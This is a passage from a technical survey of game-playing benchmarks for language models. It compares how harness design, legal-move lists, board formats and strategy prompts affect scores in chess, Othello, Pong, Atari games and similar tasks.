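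*lmgame-Bench* also measured the effects of perception and memory separately, on two games and six models, but did not do the same for the reasoning module. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, adding perception raised the scores of the two strongest models. OpenAI's o4-mini placed 1.3 boxes on average with pictures alone or with memory added, and 5.3 with perception added. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 1.0 to 6.0 with perception and did not improve with memory alone. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick scored zero under every condition, so reading the board correctly isn't enough to solve the puzzle.

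In 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together, memory mattered more, but only for weaker models:

| 2048 score (random player: 100.4) | Neither module | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
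| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |

Most of the gain for the three weakest models only brings them closer to random play. This is probably because the game stops after ten consecutive moves that change nothing. A model that misreads the board and has no record of its last move can repeat "left" ten times, which a random player almost never does. Including recent moves in the prompt lets the model detect that it is stuck.

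The memory module's reflections come from o3 and include suggestions for the next moves. Because o3 had the best or equal best harnessed score in five of the six games, some of the improvement when GPT-4o uses the module may be due to o3.

Super Mario Bros. benefited least, and Hu and colleagues explain why in their conference slides. The game pauses until the model replies with an action and a duration, such as a jump held for ten frames. The model then receives one picture, taken after the action has finished. If Mario is in mid-air, the picture doesn't show how he got there, the same single-frame problem as in Pong. Models could describe a pipe and plan to jump over it, but chose the wrong duration.

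### Comparing game scores with other tests

To find out which abilities the games measure, Hu and colleagues also ranked eight models on each game and on 20 established tests, then compared the rankings. Models that did well at Sokoban tended to do well at mathematics and coding. Rankings on Tetris and 2048 were similar to those on word and pattern puzzles, Candy Crush rankings to those on coding, and Ace Attorney rankings to those on a language test. Hu and colleagues left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

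They then tried to predict each game's ranking of the models from a weighted combination of five categories of tests: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.93 for Sokoban, at least 0.82 for Tetris, Candy Crush and Ace Attorney, and below 0.3 for 2048 and Super Mario Bros. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the formula has six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models.

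The weights are also unstable. In this version, mathematics and coding have most of the weight for Tetris. When Hu and colleagues replaced language and physics with general knowledge and puzzles, the weight on mathematics fell almost to zero and puzzles became the dominant category. The analysis supports the claim that different games draw on different abilities, but it can't establish which abilities each game draws on.

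Hu and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simplified Sokoban. Its success rate on a block-stacking task that it hadn't practiced rose from 9.0% to 29.5%, while its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, went from 89.5% to 89.0%. Models that are good at mathematics are also good at Sokoban, but practicing Sokoban did not make this model better at mathematics.

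### Playing from pixels in 2026

*AtariBench* (November 2026) is the closest successor to Atari-GPT. It tests models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 Atari games. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and the random player consistently ranked near the bottom. This is clear progress since 2024, when two of Atari-GPT's four models were no better than random on average. Agents trained on a specific game are still ahead. They were available for 16 of the games and ranked first in 14.

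Ranks show who won but not by how much, so the benchmark's main ranking can't be compared with the normalized scores from 2024. There also seems to be no published Atari test of newer models such as Claude Opus 5, so we don't know how well the strongest models of late 2026 play Pong from images.

*SPEEDRUNBENCH*, by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, measures how many frames a model needs to reach a goal in other video games. In one setting, the model plays Pokémon Blue from screenshots until it wins the first badge. Claude Opus 5 needed about 160,000 frames, GPT-5.6-sol about 283,000 and Grok 4.6 about 477,000, while the human record is roughly 40,000. Reaching the badge at all is an achievement, and a fourth model, Kimi K3, got stuck on the way. Claude Opus 5 took four times as many frames as the record, but this gap is less serious than it seems because a record holder is a much stronger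 comparison than the ordinary human player used in normalized scores.

Fujinuma and colleagues also tried a setting without pictures. The model writes the complete list of button presses for a level, and the harness replays it and reports only the frame at which the run reached the goal, or that it failed. The model can then edit the list and try again. In the platform game SuperTux, eight of eleven models found a route this way without an example to copy, taking between 1,844 and 2,405 frames. GPT-5.6-sol had taken 9,498 frames to reach the exit when playing from screenshots. As in an Atari game without added randomness, a model can improve its time by refining one sequence of button presses without seeing the screen.

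## Listing the legal moves

Pong accepts the same three actions in every frame, so a harness can list them once along with the rules. In Othello, the legal moves change after every turn, and only a few of the empty squares are legal. The harness designer has to decide how much of the search for legal moves to leave to the model.

GAMEBoT's Othello prompt lists every legal move each turn. The model only has to choose one, so a bad move is more likely to reflect poor judgment than ignorance of the rules. A harness can instead supply the list only when the model requests it, which also tests whether the model can follow a procedure. Or it can supply no list and check the move afterwards, in which case the model must apply the rules to the board correctly before its judgment can affect the result.

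ARC Prize partly lists the legal moves in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. It tells the player which actions are available in each frame, but one action also needs a position on the screen, and the player has to discover which positions do anything. In GAMEBoT's version of Surround, each player steers a growing line and loses by running into a wall or a line. Lin and colleagues ask the model to read the four neighboring squares and list its possible moves, and a program grades the answer.

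### Finding Othello's legal moves

A short program can find every legal move by applying the rule about outflanking directly:

1. Start from an empty square and pick one of the eight directions.
2. Look at the next square in that direction. If it does not contain an opposing disc, this direction fails.
3. Otherwise, continue in a straight line past any further opposing discs.
4. If the line ends at one of the player's own discs, the move is legal and all the discs in between flip. If it ends at an empty square or the edge of the board, this direction fails.

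The program repeats this for all eight directions and every empty square. At the start of the game that means 480 checks, most of which end at step 2.

GAMEBoT's opening position has black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, with Black to move. Only empty squares next to a white disc can pass step 2, and there are ten of them. Each has exactly one direction that begins with a white disc:

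| Empty square | White discs on the line | Where the line ends | Legal for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | D5 | E5, black | Yes |
| D6 | D5 | D4, black | Yes |
| E3 | E4 | E5, black | Yes |
| F4 | E4 | D4, black | Yes |
| C4 | D5 | E6, empty | No |
| D3 | E4 | F5, empty | No |
| E6 | D5 | C4, empty | No |
| F5 | E4 | D3, empty | No |
| C6 | D5, E4 | F3, empty | No |
| F3 | E4, D5 | C6, empty | No |

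The search finds the same four legal moves that GAMEBoT's prompt lists. The next four rows are Black's legal first moves on the official board, so Black's first turn is a simple test of whether a model chooses moves from the board or repeats a memorized opening.

The test has two weaknesses. C4, D3, E6 and F5 are also White's legal moves on GAMEBoT's board, so a model that plays one of them may have confused its color instead of recalling an opening. And a legal first move proves little, because a model that picked at random among the ten squares next to a white disc would choose a legal move 40% of the time. Even without these weaknesses, GAMEBoT's list of legal moves would remove most of the test's value, since a model can copy F4 from the list without looking at the board.

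### A list on request

*LLM CHESS*, published in December 2025, gives a model the list of legal moves only if the model requests it. Every turn starts a new conversation with no record of the game, and the prompt offers three actions. `get_current_board` returns the board as rows of chess symbols, `get_legal_moves` returns the legal moves, and `make_move` plays a move written as its starting and ending squares, such as `e7e5`. A model can request the board and the legal moves before it plays.

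The model loses if it uses ten exchanges without moving or fails three times in one exchange to give a valid action. A game that reaches 100 moves by each side is a draw.

The first opponent is a program that picks legal moves at random. Saplin, one of the benchmark's creators, presents it as an easy opponent to beat. Each model played 30 games as Black. The main results cover 44 models, including 15 reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering.

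| Average share of games | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drawn | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost by failing to give a valid action | 24.4% | 71.9% |

The random player almost never checkmated its opponents. Models without long reasoning lost when they could not operate the harness, and otherwise usually drew because they could not finish the game. One version of GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, which averaged 195 of a possible 200 half-moves. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning, won all 30 of its games.

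These averages overstate how well the models perform, because they exclude another 35 that scored zero. Those models lost every game by failing to give a valid action or make a move in time. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, ran out of exchanges in 90% of its games, which usually means a model is alternating between requesting the board and requesting the list of legal moves.

Models with access to the list still made illegal moves. Across a larger set of games, they made about 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves and gave 123 replies that contained no usable action. Some chose a move that was not on the list even after fetching it in the same conversation.

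Models that reason at length also chose better moves. *LLM CHESS* counts a move as a blunder if, according to the chess program Stockfish, it cuts the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length, blundered on 31.3% of its turns and found Stockfish's preferred move 4.1% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its medium setting, blundered on 4.2% of its turns and found the preferred move 19.5% of the time.

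The strongest models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The best of them, o3 on its low setting, had an estimated chess rating (Elo) of 758. The average Chess.com user is rated about 611, and the random player about −122.

The estimate is rough. As the engine's nominal rating rose from 250 to 750, o3's score (counting a draw as half a win) fell from 82% to 72%, a much smaller drop than the Elo formula predicts. It then fell to 3% against a version rated 1375, and o3 played no versions rated between 750 and 1375. Some results also depended on the servers. At its high setting, o4-mini failed to answer within ten minutes in 8 of 30 games against the engine's second level, and the benchmark counted those games as losses.

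### Changing one part at a time

*LLM CHESS* tested how much the harness mattered by repeating the games against the random player with one or two parts of the harness changed. Two models, o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, each played 30 games per version on their low settings. A draw counted as half a win.

| Version of the harness | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: three actions, board in chess symbols | 61.7% | 73.3% |
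| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both always in the prompt, only `make_move` left | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board in letters and dots | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board in the compact code FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board in FEN, no legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Earlier moves added, only `make_move` left | 66.7% | 95.0% |
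| Model plays White | 78.3% | 83.3% |

Including the legal moves in the prompt raised o4-mini's score by 20 points, although the model could already request the same list. Making a model request the list therefore also tests whether it can manage the requests. This skill has little to do with chess, but it is reasonable to measure because models increasingly work as agents that call other programs.

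Both models did worse without the list of legal moves when the board was in FEN in both versions, a comparison given in the paper's appendix. Grok 3 Mini fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, and o4-mini from 95.0% to 86.7%. The main text suggests that some models may be better off relying on their own reasoning, and o4-mini did score higher without the list than in the standard version, at 86.7% against 73.3%. But the version without the list also changed the board from symbols to FEN, which by itself raised o4-mini to 95.0%.

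Grok 3 Mini's drop is equivalent to eight lost games out of 30, which is hard to attribute to luck. o4-mini's drop is only two and a half games, so it might be chance. Even without the list, the models got some help, because the error message after an illegal move repeated the position in FEN.

The notation had to change because the symbols show where the pieces are but not whether a player may still castle, which depends on earlier moves. If the harness supplies a list of legal moves, the list shows whether castling is allowed.

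Grok 3 Mini scored about the same with all three board formats, while o4-mini gained 15 points from letters and dots and almost 22 from FEN. The studies described earlier that found no difference between formats used weaker models, so o4-mini's result is better evidence on whether notation can matter. It also suggests that a benchmark that uses only one format could rank two models wrongly.

The finding that a list of earlier moves doesn't help (see the discussion of board notation) holds only when the prompt already contains the board and the legal moves. In the standard version, the list of earlier moves helped Grok 3 Mini by 13 points and cut its blunder rate from 9.1% to 3.5%. It also cut o4-mini's blunder rate from 11.2% to 1.6%.

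### Kaggle's chess rules

Kaggle Game Arena does not give models a list of legal moves. At its first chess tournament, in August 2025, eight models played from text alone, and the organizers described the conditions as "no tools, no move validation", according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. "No move validation" must mean that a model could not test a move before submitting it, because the harness checked every move it received.

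Two secondary accounts agree on the other rules. According to Tontuf Techies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), the prompt contained the position in FEN and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and after an illegal move the model could try again up to three times. *Deep Research Report* also gives a limit of four attempts per move and adds that a model that failed all four forfeited the game. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost all four games of its match against o3 by forfeit, each within eight moves.

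The number of attempts has a large effect on results. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of finding a legal move on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Over a game of 40 moves:

| Attempts per move | Chance of failing on one move | Chance of completing the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 99.6% |

Real attempts are not independent. A model that has a bishop's position wrong will probably base its next attempt on the same mistake, so extra attempts help less than the table implies. Even so, a model that completes almost every game under one rule could forfeit a third of them under another.

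*Game Arena*, Google DeepMind's package for running these matches, can include the legal moves in the prompt, or explain after an illegal move which rule it broke. Instead of retrying, it can collect several replies to the same prompt and take the most common move. If that move is illegal, the model fails the game, even if other replies contained legal moves.

Kaggle's *Create an LLM Harness* gives firmer advice to people who write new harnesses, telling them not to list the legal moves, either in the first prompt or after a mistake. Its reasons are that a list lengthens the prompt, encourages the model to pick an entry mechanically, and spoils games in which finding the legal moves is part of the challenge. It makes an exception for information a model can't work out from the position, such as the cards in its own hand. By default, a model gets two attempts in total.

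The policy can obscure how well a model plays. According to *AutoHarness*, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in Kaggle's chess competition. The model's win-loss record therefore mostly measures how often it broke the rules, rather than how well it would have played otherwise.

*AutoHarness* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes that the model write its own checker, a program that prompts the model for a move and rejects unacceptable ones. A search then improves the program over several rounds, using feedback from the game. Planning researchers call working out which actions are valid the "action applicability" problem. For Othello, the finished checker would be something like the four steps above.

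Having a model write a program that lists the legal moves tests a different skill from having it list them itself. A model might write the eight-direction search correctly but be unable to carry it out reliably in text. Whether the player deserves credit for knowing the rules depends on whether an evaluator wants to rate the model alone or the model together with its program.

### A reported jump from 8% to 73%

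The most striking figure in favor of listing the legal moves comes from *ChessBench* (2026), a short paper that Claude wrote about a chess benchmark of the same name. It reports that giving Claude Opus the list raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. The figure is secondhand, and the paper doesn't specify which version of Opus played or how many moves it made.

The 8% looks unrepresentative. The benchmark's coherence score is a model's share of legal moves multiplied by its share of games without any illegal move. Claude Fable 5 has a coherence of 0.764 and GPT-5.4, the best model, has 0.915. Neither factor can be above 1, so at least 76% of Claude Fable 5's moves and 91% of GPT-5.4's were legal. If these scores come from games without a list of legal moves, the Opus result reflects an older model or an unusually difficult setup.

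The 73% legal-move rate is also odd, because a model that has the list only needs to copy an entry. Misreading the board can't be the whole explanation. As in *LLM CHESS*, some models evidently fail to use the list they are given.

*ChessBench* takes the jump as evidence that models lose track of the position, and argues that this causes their weak play. It acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether models lose track of the pieces or know where the pieces are but fail to work out their moves. Its rankings also weaken the claim about weak play, because among the best models, making fewer illegal moves doesn't reliably go with playing better. GPT-5.4 ranks first for coherence but fourth for playing strength, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third for coherence and first for strength.

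### Whether to supply a list

Giving models a list of legal moves lets weak ones finish their games, which is why *LLM CHESS* provides one. Without the list, many models would cluster at the bottom of the ranking, and the benchmark could not distinguish poor players from very poor ones.

Kaggle's objection about prompt length is minor for board games, since a typical Othello list has only a few entries. The worry that a list makes models choose moves mechanically is more serious, but the available evidence doesn't support it. Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini both did better with the legal moves in the prompt. However, their opponent moved at random, so avoiding blunders was nearly enough to win. The experiment therefore can't show whether a list makes a strong model think less about its move.

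Listing the legal moves can spoil the game in some positions. In checkers, a player who can capture a piece must do so, so if there is only one capture, the list gives the answer. An Othello list with one entry also gives the answer, and longer lists show how many moves the player has and any corner it can take. The model still has to work out how many moves each option would leave the opponent, which is harder and more important. GAMEBoT's list therefore removes a test of the rules but leaves most of the strategy for the model to work out.

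An evaluator who omits the list can still report legality separately from skill. ChessBenchLLM, a different benchmark from ChessBench, gives models the board, the earlier moves and their own previous reasoning, but no legal moves. A model may retry once after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The site publishes each model's rating alongside the share of its moves that were legal on the first attempt, so readers can see whether a low rating goes with frequent illegal moves. Forfeits still lower the rating, and measuring by how much would require testing the same models with a list as well.

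## Prompts that ask for strategic reasoning

A model that has the board and the legal moves still needs instructions on how to choose a move. A prompt can ask only for a move, add a general request to reason first, or teach the game's strategy and guide the model through it. GAMEBoT's prompts teach strategy, and its Othello and Pong prompts show how much a designer can add to a description of the position.

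### Action only, step by step, and taught strategy

An action-only prompt describes the position and requests a move, which the model has to name without writing out any reasoning first. A model that first writes "F2 would leave White six replies" can use that count when it names its move. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

A generic reasoning prompt asks for a chain of thought without specifying its content. *Stratagem* (2026), a method for training models on games they play against themselves, uses a typical one, which briefly describes a two-player game, gives the current position, and asks the model to "reason step by step" and put the final answer in a box. The wording suits any game because it contains no strategy.

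A strategy prompt adds knowledge about the specific game, such as the value of corners in Othello. Lin and colleagues call their prompts "tutorials" and took the advice in them from guides written by human players. They argue that the simpler prompts in earlier game benchmarks are too weak to elicit real strategic reasoning. In LLMArena and GAMABench, models were prompted only for actions, and in GTBench they were given a generic request to think step by step.

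### The Othello prompt

GAMEBoT's Othello prompt gives the model the role of an expert player and the goal of having the most discs at the end. The rest of the prompt is divided into rules, input and output.

The rules part has seven numbered points covering the board labels, the starting position, outflanking, flips in several directions, forfeited turns and the end of the game. In principle, a model that had never encountered Othello could play from these rules. The input part explains the symbols in the grid and states that the legal moves will follow.

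The output part is the longest. It informs the model that both its intermediate answers and its final move count toward its assessment. The model must then evaluate every legal move against six factors:

| Factor | Advice | Answer the model must write |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | Try to take them, and be careful with the squares next to them | Whether it can take a corner now |
| Edges | Weaker than corners, but useful for defense | None |
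| Stability | Place discs where the opponent can't easily flip them | None |
| Frontier | Have few discs next to empty squares, to limit the opponent's moves | None |
| Wedges | Almost always take a square between two opposing discs on an edge | Every square that creates a wedge |
| Mobility | Have many legal moves available | None |

The prompt ends with a note that capturing many discs early isn't always best. The model then writes a conclusion with its reasons and puts its chosen move on a separate line.

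These factors include the main ideas of Othello strategy, but the advice on mobility is easy to misapply. A model that counts its current legal moves learns nothing about which one to play, since the count is the same whatever it chooses. It has to imagine each move and count the replies that the move would allow. Take the position from the discussion of board notation, where the game began F4, F3 and Black is to move:

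| Black's move | Disc flipped | White's legal replies |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | D5 | C4, C6, E6, F5, G4 |
| D6 | D5 | C4, C6, E6, F5, G4 |
| E3 | E4 | D3, F5 |
| F2 | F3 | C4, D3, E6, F5, G2, G4 |

In this Othello position, each of Black's legal moves flips one disc, so a disc count can't distinguish between them. Black can't take a corner or create a wedge, so the correct answers to GAMEBoT's two questions are "False" and an empty list. A model could give both answers and still play F2, which leaves White six replies, instead of E3, which leaves only two.

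The explanation of wedges is also inconsistent. It defines a wedge as a move between two of the opponent's *stable* discs on an edge, but the black discs in its example, on C1 and E1 with the rest of the edge empty, aren't stable. White could play D1 and later flip C1 by playing B1. A model that applied the definition strictly would leave out a square that the example includes.

### The Pong prompt

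The Othello prompt mostly lists things to consider, while the Pong prompt contains a procedure. It explains the three actions and the coordinates, then gives the game's basic strategy in a few lines, including the advice to hit the ball near the paddle's edge.

The reply then has three labeled steps. In the observation, the model states which way the ball is moving. In the thought, it predicts the height at which the ball will reach its paddle and checks whether this height lies between the walls. If it doesn't, the ball will bounce first, so the model recalculates. After three failed checks, it stops recalculating and moves the paddle to the middle. In the action step, it chooses a number from 0 to 2.

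The four permitted directions are all diagonal, so none fits when a bounce leaves the ball at the same height in two frames. The prompt ends with one worked turn, which goes through the three example frames and concludes that the paddle should move up.

In the solved turn, the paddle moves because the predicted height, 78, lies outside its span of 59 to 75. This also implies that the paddle should stay still once it covers the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to center its paddle on the ball, which went against both this example and the advice about the paddle's edge.

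### GAMEBoT's prompt comparison

To test whether teaching strategy in the prompt helps, Lin and colleagues had each of five models play against itself, with the strategy prompt on one side and a simpler prompt on the other. Each pairing lasted 20 matches. The table shows wins, draws and losses for the side with the strategy prompt.

| Game and opposing prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
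|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, action-only | 18-0-2 | 13-3-4 | 9-7-4 | 13-4-3 | 16-0-4 |
| Tic-tac-toe, generic | 14-1-5 | 12-5-3 | 7-9-4 | 7-7-6 | 14-0-6 |
| Connect Four, action-only | 15-0-5 | 11-0-9 | 12-0-8 | 11-0-9 | 14-0-6 |
| Connect Four, generic | 12-0-8 | 12-0-8 | 10-0-10 | 11-0-9 | 13-0-7 |

The strategy prompt never lost a pairing, but many of its margins are small. Two equally good players would produce a result at least as lopsided as 15-5 about 4% of the time, and GPT-4o's 15-5 is the only Connect Four result that extreme. Across all five models, the strategy prompt won 63 of 100 Connect Four matches against the action-only prompt and 58 of 100 against the generic prompt. Equally good players would produce margins at least that large about 1% and 13% of the time, respectively.

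The evidence is much stronger in tic-tac-toe, where the strategy prompt had 69 wins and 17 losses against the action-only prompt, and 54 wins and 24 losses against the generic one. In one recorded match, Llama 3.1 70B with the generic prompt chose a move on the grounds that it gave X no immediate chance to win, although X could win on another square. With the strategy prompt, it identified that square as a win for either side and took it.

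The tic-tac-toe prompt makes such mistakes less likely. The model must check every line through every legal square, take a winning move if there is one, and otherwise block the opponent's. The prompt also includes advice on how to open and how to answer each of the opponent's first moves, which is nearly a complete guide to a game this small. The Connect Four prompt has a similar checking procedure but otherwise gives only general advice.

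Lin and colleagues did not run the comparison on Othello or Pong, so it is unknown how much those two prompts help. A gain from a near-complete guide to tic-tac-toe doesn't imply a similar gain from a prompt that lists six Othello factors without explaining how to weigh them. The comparison also changes the advice, the required questions and the solved example together, so it can't show which of them helped.

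Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained little from the strategy prompt, which tied the generic prompt at 10-0-10 in Connect Four. The model may already have been reasoning the way the strategy prompt teaches. Models also tend to reason unprompted, even when an action-only prompt forbids it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 open-weight models answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working.

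The way researchers build the action-only baseline can change the result a lot. Ariel and colleagues studied 36 models and found that a chain of thought improved the most accurate one by 2.7 percentage points over a baseline that asked it to answer without working, but by 16.0 points over one that forced it to answer directly. In about one pair of models in five, the choice of baseline reversed which model gained more. These tests weren't on games, but the problem applies to any comparison with an action-only prompt. GAMEBoT's action-only prompts ask the model to output only an action but don't force it to, so they may understate the benefit of reasoning for some models.

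### TextAtari

*TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the knowledge in the prompt separately from the way the model reasoned. The benchmark covers 23 Atari games, including Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. Like GAMEBoT, it reads the positions of objects from the console's memory, but it presents them as sentences instead of labeled numbers.

A small program for each game translates the game state into text. It first describes the game, its goal and the available actions, then inserts the current values into sentence templates. For example, the numbers 72 and 72 become "Ms. Pac-Man is at position (72, 72)", followed by her direction, lives, score and the positions of the ghosts. The program can also describe the last action and its reward. The model receives a new description about five times per second of game time.

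Li and colleagues wrote four versions of the prompt for each game, which makes 92 tasks:

| Version | Knowledge in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Basic | The game's description, its goal, the actions and the current state |
| Disguised | The same, but with "item" in place of nouns such as "ghost", "ball" and "paddle" |
| Manual | The basic version plus a summary of the game's manual, up to 300 tokens long |
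| Expert example | The basic version plus about 400 tokens of play by a trained agent, sampled every tenth step |

They combined these with three ways of prompting. The zero-shot prompt asks only for an action. The chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to "take a deep breath", think step by step, and return its reasoning and its action in two labeled fields. The reflection prompt adds a review after each episode, in which the model identifies its mistakes and writes a new plan. The prompt for the next episode includes up to three of these reviews.

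The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all small and open. Although the benchmark allows games of up to 100,000 steps, Li and colleagues stopped each run at 1,000 steps, a little over three minutes of play, to save money. They repeated every run with five random seeds. The experiments still used about 820,000 minutes of computing on A100 chips, or more than a year and a half on a single chip.

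The models scored below 10% of human performance in over 90% of cases, and the best setups came close to or slightly exceeded human performance in only two tasks. Manuals and expert examples helped most consistently, improving performance by more than 100% on average. Chain of thought and reflection helped only in some games and with some models.

A 100% improvement can be small in absolute terms, such as a rise from 3% to 6% of human performance. Still, it's notable that such short additions worked at all. A single description in Ms. Pac-Man takes several dozen words, so 400 tokens of expert play can cover only a few moments of the game.

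The uneven results for reasoning are harder to interpret because the prompts differ in more than the request to reason. The chain-of-thought prompt also contains sample dialogues and, when there is room, a record of earlier play. The reflection prompt includes a fixed statement that the model was unsuccessful, which is poor feedback after a good episode. With models this small, a long chain of thought may also add mistakes. The results don't show how current models would respond to the same prompts.

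The disguised version is also a flawed test of how much familiar words matter. If the ball and both paddles in Pong are all called "item", the model is no longer told which object is which. The general game-playing study described earlier avoided this by giving each term its own placeholder. *TextAtari* also leaves the game's description undisguised, so a model can still recognize Pong.

Reasoning can't replace information that the prompt leaves out. In *Memento 3* (2026), a language model played Pong with a chain of thought, one call per frame and no memory. It scored −19, compared with −20 for random play. With only one frame per call, the model couldn't tell which way the ball was moving. The paper's main method instead has the model write a program that predicts the game, and needs no model calls during play.

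### Looser prompts for reasoning models

GAMEBoT's detailed steps are meant for models that don't reason at length on their own. For reasoning models, Lin and colleagues wrote a more general prompt without the strict sequence, because they found that too much structure could hold these models back. They give no figures for the difference. One plausible explanation is that reasoning models have learned to explore promising moves in their own order and go back when they find a mistake, and a fixed list of steps makes this harder.

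Using two versions of the prompt makes the scores harder to compare. In a later round of Connect Four, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking beat GPT-4o by six matches to four. If each model received the prompt meant for its type, their instructions were no longer identical, and that difference could account for such a small margin.

Other evidence that reasoning models need less direction comes mostly from outside games. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites research in which step-by-step prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on tasks from cognitive psychology. It still recommends telling models to "think hard", since some of them otherwise set the length of their own reasoning. Telling a model to think harder may have a different effect from telling it to follow particular steps.

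A cleaner way to measure the effect of thinking is to keep the prompt fixed and turn the model's thinking mode on or off. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) does this with Qwen3, using a prompt that permits step-by-step reasoning in both conditions, so any difference in play must come from the thinking. This works only for models with such a switch, and Ariel and colleagues report that flagship models no longer have one. An action-only prompt can limit what those models include in their replies, but they still reason before replying.

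Past reasoning can also be useful as memory. *Reason to Play* (2026) tested eight frontier reasoning models on unfamiliar video games, with and without their reasoning from earlier steps in the prompt. When the prompt contained only observations and actions, no model solved more than 50% of the levels in any game, and the models solved between 13% and 31% overall. With their earlier reasoning included, several solved more than 80% of the levels in two of the games. The paper concludes that explicit reasoning is critical for learning a game during play. However, the experiment removed both the reasoning and the models' memory of what they had worked out, so memory may explain the result as much as reasoning does.

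More thinking doesn't reliably improve play on Atari games. *AtariBench* includes 60 questions that test whether a model can see the objects in a short sequence of frames, follow their motion and choose the next action. GPT-5.4 chose the right action 94% of the time at low reasoning effort and 83% at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 48% to 65% with reasoning on, but its accuracy on motion fell from 51% to 47%. If a model has misjudged which way a ball is moving, further reasoning may only build on the mistake.

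Strong models can use strategic information very well. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had models play against fixed strategy programs, and in one condition added the opponent's complete strategy to the rules. On a scale where 1 is the best possible response, three frontier models scored between 0.98 and 1.02 (values above 1 reflect sampling error). Without that information, the frontier scores were 0.81 and 0.71. Knowing exactly what an opponent will do is more useful than the general advice GAMEBoT provides.

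No published study seems to have compared action-only, generic and strategy prompts for Othello or Pong on current reasoning models, so designers have little evidence for choosing among them. For chess, *Game Arena*'s designers tell models to play the strongest move and give no strategic advice. But for poker, they consulted professional players and told models to start from a game-theoretically optimal strategy, departing from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. They worried that without this instruction a model might protect its chips or try to be entertaining, and so appear weaker than it is.

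### Whether a strategy prompt measures obedience

One objection to strategy prompts is that they test whether a model follows advice, when the evaluator wants to know whether it can find a good strategy. If the prompt tells every model that corners are valuable, the evaluator can't tell which models would have worked that out on their own.

Lin and colleagues defend the advice as a way to measure how well models learn from the prompt. If every model receives the rules and the basic strategy, a model that saw a lot of writing about Othello in training has less of an advantage. The *TextAtari* results give this some support, since small models did use the manuals. But a prompt can't remove what a model already knows, so a model that has memorized opening theory can still use it along with the six factors, unless GAMEBoT's mirrored starting position disrupts it.

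A model that follows instructions more closely can also play worse. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that plays in a style requested in ordinary language. The version with additional training on style requests followed them more closely, but it lost much more strength when asked to attack. In a benchmark that includes bad advice, the more obedient model would therefore do worse than a strong player that ignored the advice.

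Even one sentence about a player's priorities could affect its score. *AtariBench* reports that when the prompt for the shooting game Phoenix made avoiding bombs the top priority, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score rose from 177.9 to 195.4. The benchmark's designers responded by giving every run a fixed 30 seconds, so that cautious players couldn't score more just by surviving longer. This example is weak evidence, because the average in similar runs had a standard error of about 19 points, more than the increase itself. The concern is still reasonable, since cautious players get more time to score in a game that continues until the player dies.

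However, following strategic advice takes skill that many models lack. Lin and colleagues told models playing poker to check rather than fold when nobody had raised, since checking costs nothing, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often folded anyway. In the 2026 poker matches in *Game Arena*, models played very differently despite receiving the same strategic instructions. When the opponent raised before any shared cards were on the table, GPT-5.2 folded 7.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro folded 43.8% of the time. GPT-5.2 won the most money, and Gemini 3 Pro lost money overall.

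Each model in GAMEBoT's comparison played only against itself, so the results show which prompt suited that model better, but not whether the advice changes how the models rank. The advice might change the ranking, because it helped some models more than others. In tic-tac-toe, GPT-4o with the advice won 16 more matches than it lost against the action-only prompt, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet won only five more. An evaluator could test for a change by having all the models play the same opponents twice, once with each prompt, and publishing both rankings.

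The objection is strongest for tic-tac-toe, where a model can play well by following the instructions in order. It is weaker for Othello, because the prompt gives few priorities. When one move takes an edge square and another leaves the opponent fewer replies, the model has to weigh one advantage against the other.

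## Reading the reply and scoring format compliance

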